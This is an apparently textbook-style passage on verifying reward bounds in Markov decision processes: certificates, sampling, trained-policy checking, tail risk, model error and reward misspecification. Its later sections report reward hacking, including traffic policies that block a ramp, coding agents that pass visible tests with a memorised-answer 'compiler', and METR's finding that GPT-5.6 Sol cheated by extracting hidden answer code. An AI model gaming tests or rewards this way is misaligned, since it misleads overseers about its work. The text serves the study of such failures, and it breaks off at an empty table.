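For a lower bound, the inequality is reversed, so the claimed bound must not exceed the right-hand side. The value 2 satisfies this inequality too, so the greatest expected number of steps is exactly 2. Infinity would also satisfy it, because 1 + 0.5 × ∞ is infinite. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require further ranks for any infinite lower bound, as evidence that a run can miss the target. Upper bounds on a minimum need ranks that follow only the actions consistent with the claimed bounds. In the version of the robot's model with free waiting, a claim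 of 0 satisfies the inequality because of "wait", but the checker rejects it because "wait" never brings the robot closer to the target.

#### The proof and the checker

The argument that these conditions imply the bounds could contain a mistake, so Chatterjee and colleagues proved the implication in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. They also generated an executable checker that calculates with exact fractions from the same formalization. Their proof does not cover the software that turns a PRISM file into an explicit list of states and transitions, or the software that writes and reads the files for the checker.

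The solver that produces a certificate can be unverified software. The team extended the model checker Storm to output certificates from exact policy iteration and from interval iteration. Every certificate from exact policy iteration was valid, because its values satisfy the equations exactly. Certificates from floating-point interval iteration often failed the check, because rounding had pushed some value slightly to the wrong side of the inequality. It helped to round the upper sequence up and the lower sequence down, and to move each value only part of the way towards its new value in each round. The checks also exposed bugs in the team's additions to Storm during development.

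The experiments used 447 instances, most of them from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models and properties. The team required the upper and lower bounds to agree to within a relative difference of 10⁻⁶ and allowed 15 minutes per run. Exact policy iteration or the best version of interval iteration certified 396 of the instances. Producing a certificate usually took up to twice as long as ordinary exact policy iteration, or about 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. Adding the verified checker roughly doubled the time again and caused some more runs to exceed the time or memory limit. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute to certify, while those with more than 10 million usually ran out of time.

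Researchers can also verify the solver itself. Kohlen and colleagues, cited by Hartmanns and Modderman, formally verified a floating-point implementation of interval iteration. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certificates to several objectives at once.

### Sampling runs

When a model has too many states to store, statistical model checking can instead estimate the expected reward from simulated runs. It reports the average over those runs and an interval with a confidence level. At a level of 95%, a sound method produces an interval that contains the true value in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever the true value is. The result of a single analysis may still be wrong, and more runs can make this less likely but not impossible.

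Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many tools fall short of the confidence they claim. A common cause is the textbook confidence interval based on the normal distribution. Suppose a failure has probability 0.001 and the program simulates 100 runs. With probability about 0.9, no run fails, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, which excludes the true probability.

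Expected rewards are harder to estimate because one rare run can have a very large reward. If one run in a million collects a reward of a million, it adds 1 to the mean, but a sample of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. Standard methods therefore need limits on the reward of a single run. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2014) gives the required number of runs as ln(2/δ) × (b − a)² / (2ε²), where rewards lie between a and b, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. The robot's sensor reward at one instant lies between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 runs. The sum over ten steps lies between 0 and 10, so the same error and confidence require 18,445 runs.

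A reward accumulated up to a target usually has no such limit. A robot that always cleans may need any number of steps. Budde and colleagues prove that a sound interval can be derived from properties of the chain, such as its number of states and smallest transition probability, but the limits they obtain are too large to use. They instead recommend a method that gives a guaranteed lower bound, which approaches the true mean as the number of runs grows. Like basic value iteration, this method can refute a claim that the robot needs at most 1.95 steps on average, but it cannot prove that the robot needs at most 2.05.

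Sampling also can't prove that a run reaches the target with probability 1, even if every simulated run reaches it. Legay and colleagues add a statistical test of whether the probability of reaching the target within a long time limit is close to 1, and report its result alongside the expected reward.

To simulate an MDP, the program must first fix a policy. Legay and colleagues draw policies at random and repeatedly discard the worse half. Their estimates were within 1% of the true extremes in two case studies, and they obtained correct values in about 8 seconds each for a family of models, most of which are too large for numerical methods. In a model of a gossip protocol, however, the estimates became less accurate after about 75 time steps, apparently because good policies were too rare for the sample. They give no statistical confidence that the best policy in a sample is close to the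 best overall. Sampling can find a policy that violates a bound meant to hold for all policies, but a sample without violations is weak evidence that none exists.

### The reward structure as an input

Designers who compute a bound with Storm and pass its certificate to the verified checker no longer have to trust the solver. The check would fail if a software bug, a rounding error or an iteration that stopped too early had produced a false bound. Designers still have to trust the software that builds the model and reads the files.

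They also rely on the reward structure, which every method in this section takes as input. If the designers counted each step in "dirty" as 3 instead of 1, the greatest expected total would be 6, and a certificate with x = 6 would pass, because 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.

Certificates also apply to the sensor's reward. Forejt and colleagues show how to turn a property such as `C<=3` into a reachability property by adding a step counter to the state. A certificate can then prove that the greatest expected sensor reward over three steps is 2. The robot earns this reward by covering the dirt immediately, which gives it a true reward of 0.

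## What a verified bound leaves open when the reward is right

Suppose the robot's designers want only a floor with no visible dirt. The sensor's reward is then the true reward, and covering the dirt is as good as binning it. Even so, a correct bound on the expected reward may not apply to the policy the robot will follow. Individual runs can also be much worse than the mean, and the bound depends on the model's probabilities.

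### One policy, every policy, some policy

Over three steps, the expected sensor reward is 1.25 if the robot always cleans and 2 if it covers the dirt immediately. The expected rewards of all other policies fall between these values. For example, a robot that cleans once and then covers any remaining dirt collects 1.5 on average. PRISM returns 1.25 for the query `R{"specified"}min=? [ C<=3 ]` and 2 for `R{"specified"}max=? [ C<=3 ]`.

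| Claim | How to check it | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| One named policy meets the bound | Fix the policy and check the resulting Markov chain | Always cleaning collects 1.25 |
| Every policy meets the bound | Compare a lower bound with the minimum, or an upper bound with the maximum | Every policy collects at least 1.25 and at most 2 |
| Some policy meets the bound | Compare a lower bound with the maximum, or an upper bound with the minimum | Some policy collects 2 |

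A bound over all policies holds for any controller the designers might install. The maximum of 2 shows only that a controller with this value exists. Designers can rely on that value if they install the policy that attains it, which Storm can return along with the maximum.

A PRISM property with a bound is true only if it holds for every policy, so a property and its opposite can both be false. `R{"specified"}>=1.5 [ C<=3 ]` is false because the policy of always cleaning collects less, and `R{"specified"}<1.5 [ C<=3 ]` is false because a policy of covering collects more. The second result proves that some policy collects at least 1.5. In *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, Ummels and Baier (2013) avoid the ambiguity by writing "for all" or "there exists" in front of the property.

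"Every policy" can also mean every policy in a restricted class. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* points out that algorithms often take the best or worst value only over policies that reach the target with probability 1. For the target "binned", the only such policy is to always clean, which takes 2 steps on average. A bound of 2 over this class does not apply to a robot that covers the dirt and never reaches "binned".

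### Checking a trained policy

Deleting actions from the model file by hand, as in the robot example, is impractical when the policy is a neural network. Such networks usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, using the rewards it collects. The network's weights don't give a readable rule, but a program can query the network in any state and record its action. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool of that name that builds the Markov chain induced by a trained policy in this way:

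1. Start in the initial state of the MDP and query the policy for an action.
2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with the probability given in the MDP.
3. Repeat for each new state until no more appear, skipping states that do not matter for the property.

COOL-MC then passes the chain to Storm. For a robot that covers the dirt, the search would build only the states "dirty" and "covered", never "binned". The method works for a network of any size because it only needs the network's output, but it requires a memoryless policy and a finite set of states and actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) extracts a Markov chain from a different kind of network, which generates a sequence piece by piece.

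When a trained policy chooses its actions at random, Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight each transition by the probability that the policy chooses the corresponding action. If the robot cleans with probability 0.9 and covers with probability 0.1, it moves from "dirty" to "binned" with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and to "covered" with probability 0.1. Its expected sensor reward over three steps is about 1.35.

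The original COOL-MC kept only the most probable action in each state, which would turn this policy into always cleaning, with a value of 1.25. The error was much larger for a policy that Gross and Spieker trained to play a game in which the player climbs a wall and avoids falling objects. The probability of a collision was 1 for the policy as trained, but 0 when only the most probable actions were kept. In another game, a trained policy got a chicken across a road with probability 0.7, whereas the maximum over all policies was 1.

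#### A policy for ordering platelets

The case study *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a policy that orders blood platelets for a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Platelets last about five days, so large orders lead to waste and small ones to shortages. The model records the weekday, the stock at each age and the pending order. Its reward structure assigns a penalty of 5 to each unit of unmet demand and 1 to each expired unit. Gross trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons on 25,000 simulated episodes.

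The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but COOL-MC needed only 5,209 of them to check the trained policy for stockouts. Storm computed that within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day), the stock runs out with probability 2.9% and reaches the storage limit with probability 1.1%. In about half of the stockouts, the stock stayed at five units or more until it ran out, so staff would have had no warning from a low stock level.

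Gross also used the full MDP to compute the lowest probabilities that any policy can achieve, which were about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a stockout and 0 for full storage. Each is the minimum for one risk alone, and different policies may achieve them. A bank that never orders will not fill its storage, but it will soon run out of platelets. The gap between 2.9% and almost 0 therefore does not show how close the trained policy is to the lowest expected cost. To find the trained policy's expected cost, Storm would have to accumulate the penalties on the induced chain, as it does for any other expected-reward property.

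#### Changes to the policy or the task

A bound verified for one policy no longer applies once the policy changes. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had large language models write the weights of small policy networks directly. One network controlled a simulated taxi that had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger when it had less than 4 units of fuel. The network met this requirement with probability 1. A language model then edited the weights to correct the network's choices in individual states. The share of states in which the network chose an optimal action rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Checking the edited network with the model checker Storm revealed the problem, and one more round of edits fixed it.

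A change in the task can have the same effect. Six other networks all completed two taxi jobs with probability 1. When Gross added a third job, four of them still succeeded with probability 1, and two always failed. Checking the original property could not have revealed this difference, because its runs ended when the second job was done.

### Averages and bad runs

Suppose the robot has no rug and can't cover the dirt, so the sensor reads clear only when the dirt is in the bin. Besides "clean", it has an action "vacuum", which finishes in one step with probability 0.95. Otherwise the vacuum jams, and the robot needs 20 steps in total. The mean for "vacuum" is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 steps, slightly better than the mean of 2 for always choosing "clean".

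| Measure of the number of steps | Always clean | Vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.95 |
| Probability of 20 steps or more | 0.000002 | 0.05 |
| Steps that suffice with probability at least 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| Steps that suffice with probability at least 0.98 | 6 | 20 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of runs | 5.25 | 10.5 |

Both policies satisfy the property "the expected number of steps is at most 2", and a designer who minimises the mean would choose the vacuum. Whether this is the right choice depends on how bad a delay of 20 steps would be. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of steps, the mean is the right measure. A designer who cares more about long delays needs another property, or a penalty that rises faster than the number of steps.

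*COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, shows how little a rare disaster can affect expected reward. A trained policy maintains three bridges over 20 years and earns between 0.5 and 1 for each year when none fails. The probability that at least one bridge fails during the 20 years is 3.55%. Even if a failure erased all 20 years of reward, failures would reduce the expected total by at most 0.0355 × 20 = 0.71. A designer who saw only the expected reward could easily mistake this loss for slightly higher spending on maintenance.

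#### What a mean does imply

An upper bound on the mean of a non-negative cost also limits the probability of very high costs. Let C be the cost of a run, and suppose its mean is at most 2. Runs with a cost of 20 or more contribute at least 20 × P(C ≥ 20) to the mean, and all other runs contribute at least 0. Therefore

20 × P(C ≥ 20) ≤ E[C] ≤ 2,

so a cost of 20 or more has probability at most 0.1. In general, if the mean is at most m, a cost of c or more has probability at most m/c. This is Markov's inequality. If a model checker has verified the mean for every policy, the limit on high costs holds for every policy too.

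The mean alone can't give a lower limit, because a cost that is 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise has a mean of exactly 2. But the limit is often far above the true probability, which is 0.05 and 0.000002 for the two robot policies.

A lower bound on a benefit is less informative, because a small chance of a very large reward can produce a high mean. It becomes useful if the reward has a known maximum. In the original model with the rug, the sensor reward over three steps is at most 2, and its mean is at least 1.25 under every policy. The mean is at most 2 times the probability that the sensor reads clear at least once, so that probability is at least 1.25 / 2 = 0.625, compared with a true minimum of 0.75.

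#### Properties that constrain the tail

The simplest remedy is to limit the probability of bad runs. `P>=0.99 [ F<=19 s=1 ]` requires the robot to bin the dirt within 19 steps with probability at least 0.99. Always cleaning satisfies this property, but vacuuming does not. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) generalises this approach to the distribution of accumulated reward. It notes that a mean can be a poor summary if the distribution is wide or lopsided, or has several peaks.

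A quantile query takes a required probability p and returns a reward bound. Ummels and Baier define this bound as the smallest r such that, with probability at least p, a run reaches the target with an accumulated reward of at most r. Their examples include the waiting time that a process will not exceed with probability above 0.9, and the initial energy budget that is enough to finish all tasks with probability above 0.98. Both queries cover every policy, so each answer is a worst-case guarantee.

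Their algorithm computes a quantile by trying increasing values of r until the probability is high enough, and a bound calculated in advance limits the search. For MDPs, the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the input. For Markov chains with whole-number rewards, it is polynomial in the size of the chain and the largest reward.

Tail properties can also require more complicated policies. Suppose the robot has to finish within two steps. If it vacuums immediately, it succeeds with probability 0.95. If it cleans first and vacuums only if that fails, it succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975. But with one step left, vacuuming is better than cleaning, so the policy has to track how many steps remain, as it may for `C<=k`.

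A quantile can also miss a disaster just beyond the chosen probability. In the table, the vacuum looks better at 0.9 because it finishes in one step in 95% of runs, and the quantile is unaffected by how long the other 5% take. Conditional value-at-risk avoids this problem by averaging over the worst fraction of runs. In the worst 10% of the vacuum's runs, half take 20 steps and half take 1, so the mean is 10.5. For always cleaning, it is 5.25. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) studies constraints on conditional value-at-risk for Markov chains and MDPs, and combines them with constraints on the mean and on quantiles. A designer could require a mean of at most 2 steps over all runs and at most 6 over the worst tenth, which always cleaning would meet and vacuuming would not.

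### When the transition probabilities are wrong

All these properties, including those about the tail, depend on the model's transition probabilities. If cleaning succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, a robot that always cleans needs 5 steps on average instead of 2. Its expected sensor reward over three steps falls from 1.25 to 0.56, well below the verified minimum.

For a fixed number of steps, it is possible to limit the effect of such errors. Suppose each state has a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the model's next-state distribution differs from the real one by at most δ in total variation. This means that the two distributions never assign probabilities more than δ apart to any set of next states. For example, if cleaning succeeds with probability 0.499 instead of 0.5, the total variation distance is 0.001. The limit follows from a comparison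 of the model with the real system, starting in the same state and under the same policy:

1. At each step, one can pair the random outcomes of the two systems so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. By step i, the two have separated with probability at most iδ.
3. Their rewards are equal until they separate and differ by at most 1 afterwards, so their expected rewards at step i differ by at most iδ.
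4. Over the first k steps, the expected totals differ by at most δ × (0 + 1 + … + (k − 1)) = δk(k − 1)/2.

For k = 100 and δ = 0.001, the error is at most 0.001 × 100 × 99 / 2 = 4.95. If a model checker has verified an expected total of at least 90, the real value is at least 85.05. The argument works for any policy, so the minimum and maximum over all policies also change by at most 4.95. This bound does not include any error in the reward.

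The real error can come close to this limit. Suppose the machine in the model always works and earns 1 per step, but the real machine breaks down permanently with probability 0.001 at each step. Over 100 steps, the model gives a total of 100, while the real mean is about 95.2. The limit grows with the square of the number of steps, and for 1,000 steps it is 499.5, out of a possible total of 1,000.

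No such limit exists for a reward accumulated up to a target. If cleaning succeeds once in a million attempts in the model but twice in a million in reality, δ is only 0.000001, but the expected number of steps is 1,000,000 in the model and 500,000 in reality. If the model omits a transition to a trap, its expected reward can be finite while the true value is infinite under PRISM's convention.

#### Known errors and ranges

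The platelet model contains one error whose size is easy to calculate. Demand follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, but Gross cut it off at 20 units a day and rescaled the remaining probabilities. The omitted part has a probability of about 0.0001 on Wednesdays, when mean demand is 8 units, and much less on other days. Over 100 days, the cut-off therefore changes the probability of a stockout by less than 0.002. The trained policy's figure of 2.9% is still informative, but this bound is too loose to confirm the optimum of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to near its stated precision.

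A wrong estimate of demand would matter far more. If the real mean on Wednesdays were 8.8 units, the total variation distance on those days would be about 0.11. After ten Wednesdays, the bound on the error would exceed 1, so it would no longer constrain a probability. Gross warns that the demand figures come from a single region and that the verified policy may not transfer to other hospitals.

Designers who are unsure of a probability can give a range instead, which makes the model an interval MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) demonstrates Storm's support for such models. If cleaning succeeds with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, the minimum expected sensor reward over three steps is about 1.15. The general limit, with δ = 0.05 and k = 3, guarantees only 1.25 − 0.15 = 1.10. The interval calculation gives a better guarantee because it accounts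 for where the uncertainty lies.

A policy can be optimal in the model and still be fragile outside it. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a model built from about 17,000 patient records, with a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death. Gross computed the highest survival probability that any policy can achieve in this model and trained a policy that attains it. Gross then found that the policy relied mainly on earlier doses instead of the patient's changing condition, and suggests that such a rule might fail on patients unlike those in the data. Choosing a policy for its high score can add to this problem, because errors in the model may have inflated the score.

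### Testing the model at run time

Once a system is running, its behaviour provides evidence about the model. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor, a program that compares the model's predictions with what happens. ("Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the real system.) Before each step, the monitor uses the model to calculate the probabilities of the possible next states. After the step, it scores this prediction against the observed state and updates the average score.

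One of the scores they use is the Brier score. It adds up, over all possible next states, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the state occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The monitor reports an interval around the average score. With a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%, these intervals contain the true expected average at every time step, so the user can check them at any time without invalidating the guarantee.

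A score can be hard to interpret by itself. The robot's model predicts success and failure of "clean" with probability 0.5 each, so its Brier score is always 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, even if cleaning really succeeds with probability 0.2. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also compare the model with a reference model. In this case, a reference that predicts success with probability 0.2 would score 0.32 on average, and the difference of 0.18 would eventually show that the robot's model is worse.

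They tested the comparison on eight Markov chains from PRISM's benchmark collection, using deliberately damaged models. When they inverted the transition probabilities, so that likely transitions became unlikely, the monitor needed on average between 29 and 52 observations to establish that the correct model was better. With milder random errors, it needed between 71 and 105 observations for five of the chains and reached no decision within 1,000 for the other three. Small errors can thus remain undetected for a long time, and over many steps they can change an expected total considerably.

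An average score can also hide an error that matters for the verified property. In one example from Henzinger and colleagues, the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave, and the probability of staying safe is 0.9. The real system can leave the group, so its probability of staying safe forever is 0. A single observed exit refutes the verified result but has little effect on an average over many ordinary steps. Their monitor lets the user give such transitions more weight, and the weighted version detected the error earlier.

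The guarantee covers only predictions the monitor has already scored. Without further assumptions, it does not show that the system will behave the same way later. The scores also come only from the states and actions that occurred, whereas the limit of δk(k − 1)/2 requires δ to hold wherever the policy might lead. If the robot has always cleaned, its record contains no data about covering the dirt. The designers could have thousands of accurate predictions about "clean" and still not know whether the rug hides the dirt as reliably as the model assumes.

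## How specified rewards depart from designers' objectives

The robot's designers wanted the dirt in the bin but measured whether any dirt was in view. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three types of misspecification: measuring a stand-in for the goal, as these designers did, using the wrong weights, and using too narrow a scope.

Road traffic illustrates three types of reward misspecification. Suppose a city wants short journeys and little hard acceleration, because hard acceleration increases carbon emissions. If its reward measures both but penalises acceleration too little, the weights are wrong ("misweighting"). If the reward uses average speed instead of average journey time to measure congestion, it uses the wrong proxy ("ontological" misspecification). If it measures speed only on highways, its scope is too narrow, and a policy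 can score well by pushing congestion onto local streets.

The types of misspecification overlap. A reward that omits a cost gives it a weight of zero, which could count as misweighting, yet Pan and colleagues class one such reward as ontological. The classification is still used, for example in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). It is most useful as a checklist for finding mistakes in a reward.

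### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained policies on each specified reward, which they call the "proxy", and scored them by the true reward. They varied the policies' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the simulator.

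| Simulator | What is wrong with the specified reward | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Stand-in | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
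| Pandemic | Too small a weight on health | Weights | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Stand-in | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too small a weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Stand-in | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of the patient's costs | Stand-in | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them it fell suddenly, when the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour at some network size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and warn that extrapolating from smaller networks would not predict it.

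One of these switches occurred where cars merge onto a highway. The policy controlled cars on the ramp, a standard model of human driving controlled the others, and the specified reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

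A simplified calculation shows how average speed and average journey time can both rise. Ten cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to travel. If the eleventh car merges, all eleven drive at 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 40 seconds. The average speed is then 250 / 11 ≈ 22.7 metres per second. Even if the stranded car's journey time is capped at 300 seconds, the average journey takes (10 × 40 + 300) / 11 ≈ 63.6 seconds.

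With steps of one second, the property `R{"mean_speed"}>=22 [ I=20 ]` requires the expected mean speed at 20 seconds to be at least 22. It is true for the policy that blocks the ramp and false for the one that merges, because ten faster cars outweigh the car that never arrives in the average. The expected time until every car has arrived would reveal the problem, since it is 50 seconds if the car merges and infinite, under PRISM's convention, if it does not.

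In the pandemic simulator, the policy could tighten or relax social distancing each day. When the reward left out political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Such a policy would do well if judged by a verified upper bound on the expected total of health and economic costs over 200 days. The bound would not account for the public anger that restrictions may cause when few people are visibly ill.

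Whether the reward was misspecified is more debatable in the insulin case. The specified reward measured the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the patient's expected costs as the true reward, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. One avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. An upper bound on expected health risk would hold for this treatment but would not limit its cost. A doctor might well consider health risk the right objective, in which case the reward was correct and the larger networks did better. In all nine cases, the result depends on the true reward the experimenters chose.

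A proxy reward that differs from the true reward can also be harmless. One proxy in Riverraid rewarded the policy for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints. But some policies exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, so they collected the survival reward without flying. These policies would also satisfy a lower bound on expected survival time.

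Network size was one measure of capability, and others were precision of control and length of training. In traffic, more precise control of acceleration lowered the true reward while leaving the specified reward roughly unchanged. In Riverraid with the wrong weight on smooth movement, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. Larger networks had not caused this drop.

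#### Correlation as reassurance

A bad reward can still correlate positively with the true one, so checking the correlation may not catch it. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs per policy and found that it was positive in most cases, including cases in which the true reward fell as networks grew. Only average speed at the merge correlated negatively with its true reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and measured the correlation under a "base policy", the behaviour a designer would have in mind when writing the reward. For traffic, this was a model of human driving. Under that policy, higher average speed went with shorter journeys, so speed looked like a sensible reward. When they trained a policy to maximise speed, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the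 base policy. The correlation had reflected how people drive, and people don't park on a ramp to raise the average speed of other cars. In the other two simulators, the correlation also broke down under training and the true reward fell below that of the base policy.

### Do more capable systems do worse?

Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high specified reward in a way its designers did not want. Pan and colleagues expected it to become more pronounced as systems grew. Their evidence came from nine rewards that they had designed to be wrong, so it can't show how often real rewards fail. Later experiments with language models found a less consistent effect of capability.

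In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs) 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agents could run visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests joined tables and grouped rows separately, while the hidden tests did both in one query. Weak and strong agents alike passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger agents did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two pass rates was smaller, but even the strongest still had a gap.

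The gap also grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose reference solution had more than 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. That program would satisfy a property requiring an expected visible pass rate of at least 0.95, even though it could not compile anything outside the table.

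These findings don't contradict the traffic result. A correct program passes both sets of tests, so a better programmer can raise both scores. On the highway, the behaviour with the highest average speed makes journeys longer, so a better optimiser does more harm. *SpecBench* also counts the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking, although a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it cannot make the features work together.

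Two other papers found opposite trends with model size, so capability alone does not predict whether a model will hack its specified reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models, but the rate was still 11.9% in the best case, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that in one environment hacking appeared only above a certain model size, much as in the traffic simulator.

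### Published rewards for autonomous driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines rewards that experts wrote in earnest, taken from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. The 19 include every such publication the team could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues.

In 13 of the 19 publications, and arguably in two more, the reward covered behaviour that usually accompanies good driving as well as outcomes such as arriving safely. This practice, called reward shaping, is tempting because a car learns slowly if it receives a reward only at the end of a trip. The behaviours rewarded in the 13 publications included staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, steering straight and not changing lanes. A penalty for lane changes can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving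 unpredictably. A verified bound of one expected lane change per trip would still hold if the car never gave such a pedestrian more room.

Some methods add shaping rewards without changing which policies are best. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 publications in detail, and none discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward. One of the eight reported that its cars, trained for a racing game, failed to take the best line through the track, partly because the shaping reward kept them in the centre.

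#### Crashing or staying parked

For ten of the publications, Knox and colleagues tried to establish the full reward function, usually by writing to the researchers. They got enough detail on nine to calculate the total reward of a given trip. They first compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays safely parked, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

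A driving reward can depart from its designer's objective by putting too little weight on collisions. Suppose a car earns up to 100 points in proportion to the distance it completes and loses 20 for a collision. Crashing halfway then earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, which is more than the 0 it earns by staying parked.

If the designers raise the penalty to 150, the crash earns −100, so the reward now prefers the parked car. It may still tolerate far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the probability of success p at which a reward rates driving and staying parked as equally good. A successful trip earns 100 in the example, so

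100p − 100(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.5, or one crash for every successful trip. On a 10-kilometre route, the car covers 10 kilometres on the successful trip and 5 before the crash, so the reward accepts one collision every 15 kilometres.

Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the drunk driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for drivers that age by 37, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, and they say that real-world standards should not apply to it.

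A model checker would not detect that such a reward is misspecified. Suppose a car completes 60% of its trips and crashes halfway on the other 40%. With the penalty of 150, its expected score is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. PRISM accepts negative numbers in instantaneous rewards, so the designers could store the final score in the state where a trip ends and check `R{"score"}>=20 [ I=k ]`, with k large enough for every trip to have ended. The property is true, but it doesn't measure the crash rate, which the query `P=? [ F crash ]` would return as 0.4.

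#### How much the counts show

The researchers could reply that they wrote these rewards for training, when a severe collision penalty may teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the car improves. Knox and colleagues also calculated total rewards without discounting, while nearly all the publications used discounting in training, so the discounted totals could rank some trips differently.

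All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. This helps explain how rewards that favor a crash could pass peer review, because the researchers judged them by the driving they produced with one learning method and one length of training. Such testing is weak support for using the same reward in a verified property, which must be meaningful for every policy it covers.

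The publications date from 2017 to 2020, and later reviews have not repeated the calculations. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the driving rewards it reviewed added up their terms, that nine publications left out passenger comfort, and that none adapted the reward to the driving context. The only method it found for validating a driving reward was Knox and colleagues' set of manual checks. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) catalogues the reward terms in use without testing them. Seven in nine and none in nine therefore remain the best available counts of how often expert-written rewards fail simple tests, although they come from a small sample in one field.

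### Scores for AI systems

Tests of AI systems also assign rewards. A program runs the system's answer and records 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The true reward would depend on whether the system did the task as its designers intended.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

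The result depends on how detected cheating is scored. The table shows METR's estimates alongside a hypothetical model that passes eight of ten tasks, three of those eight by cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Invented model's pass rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
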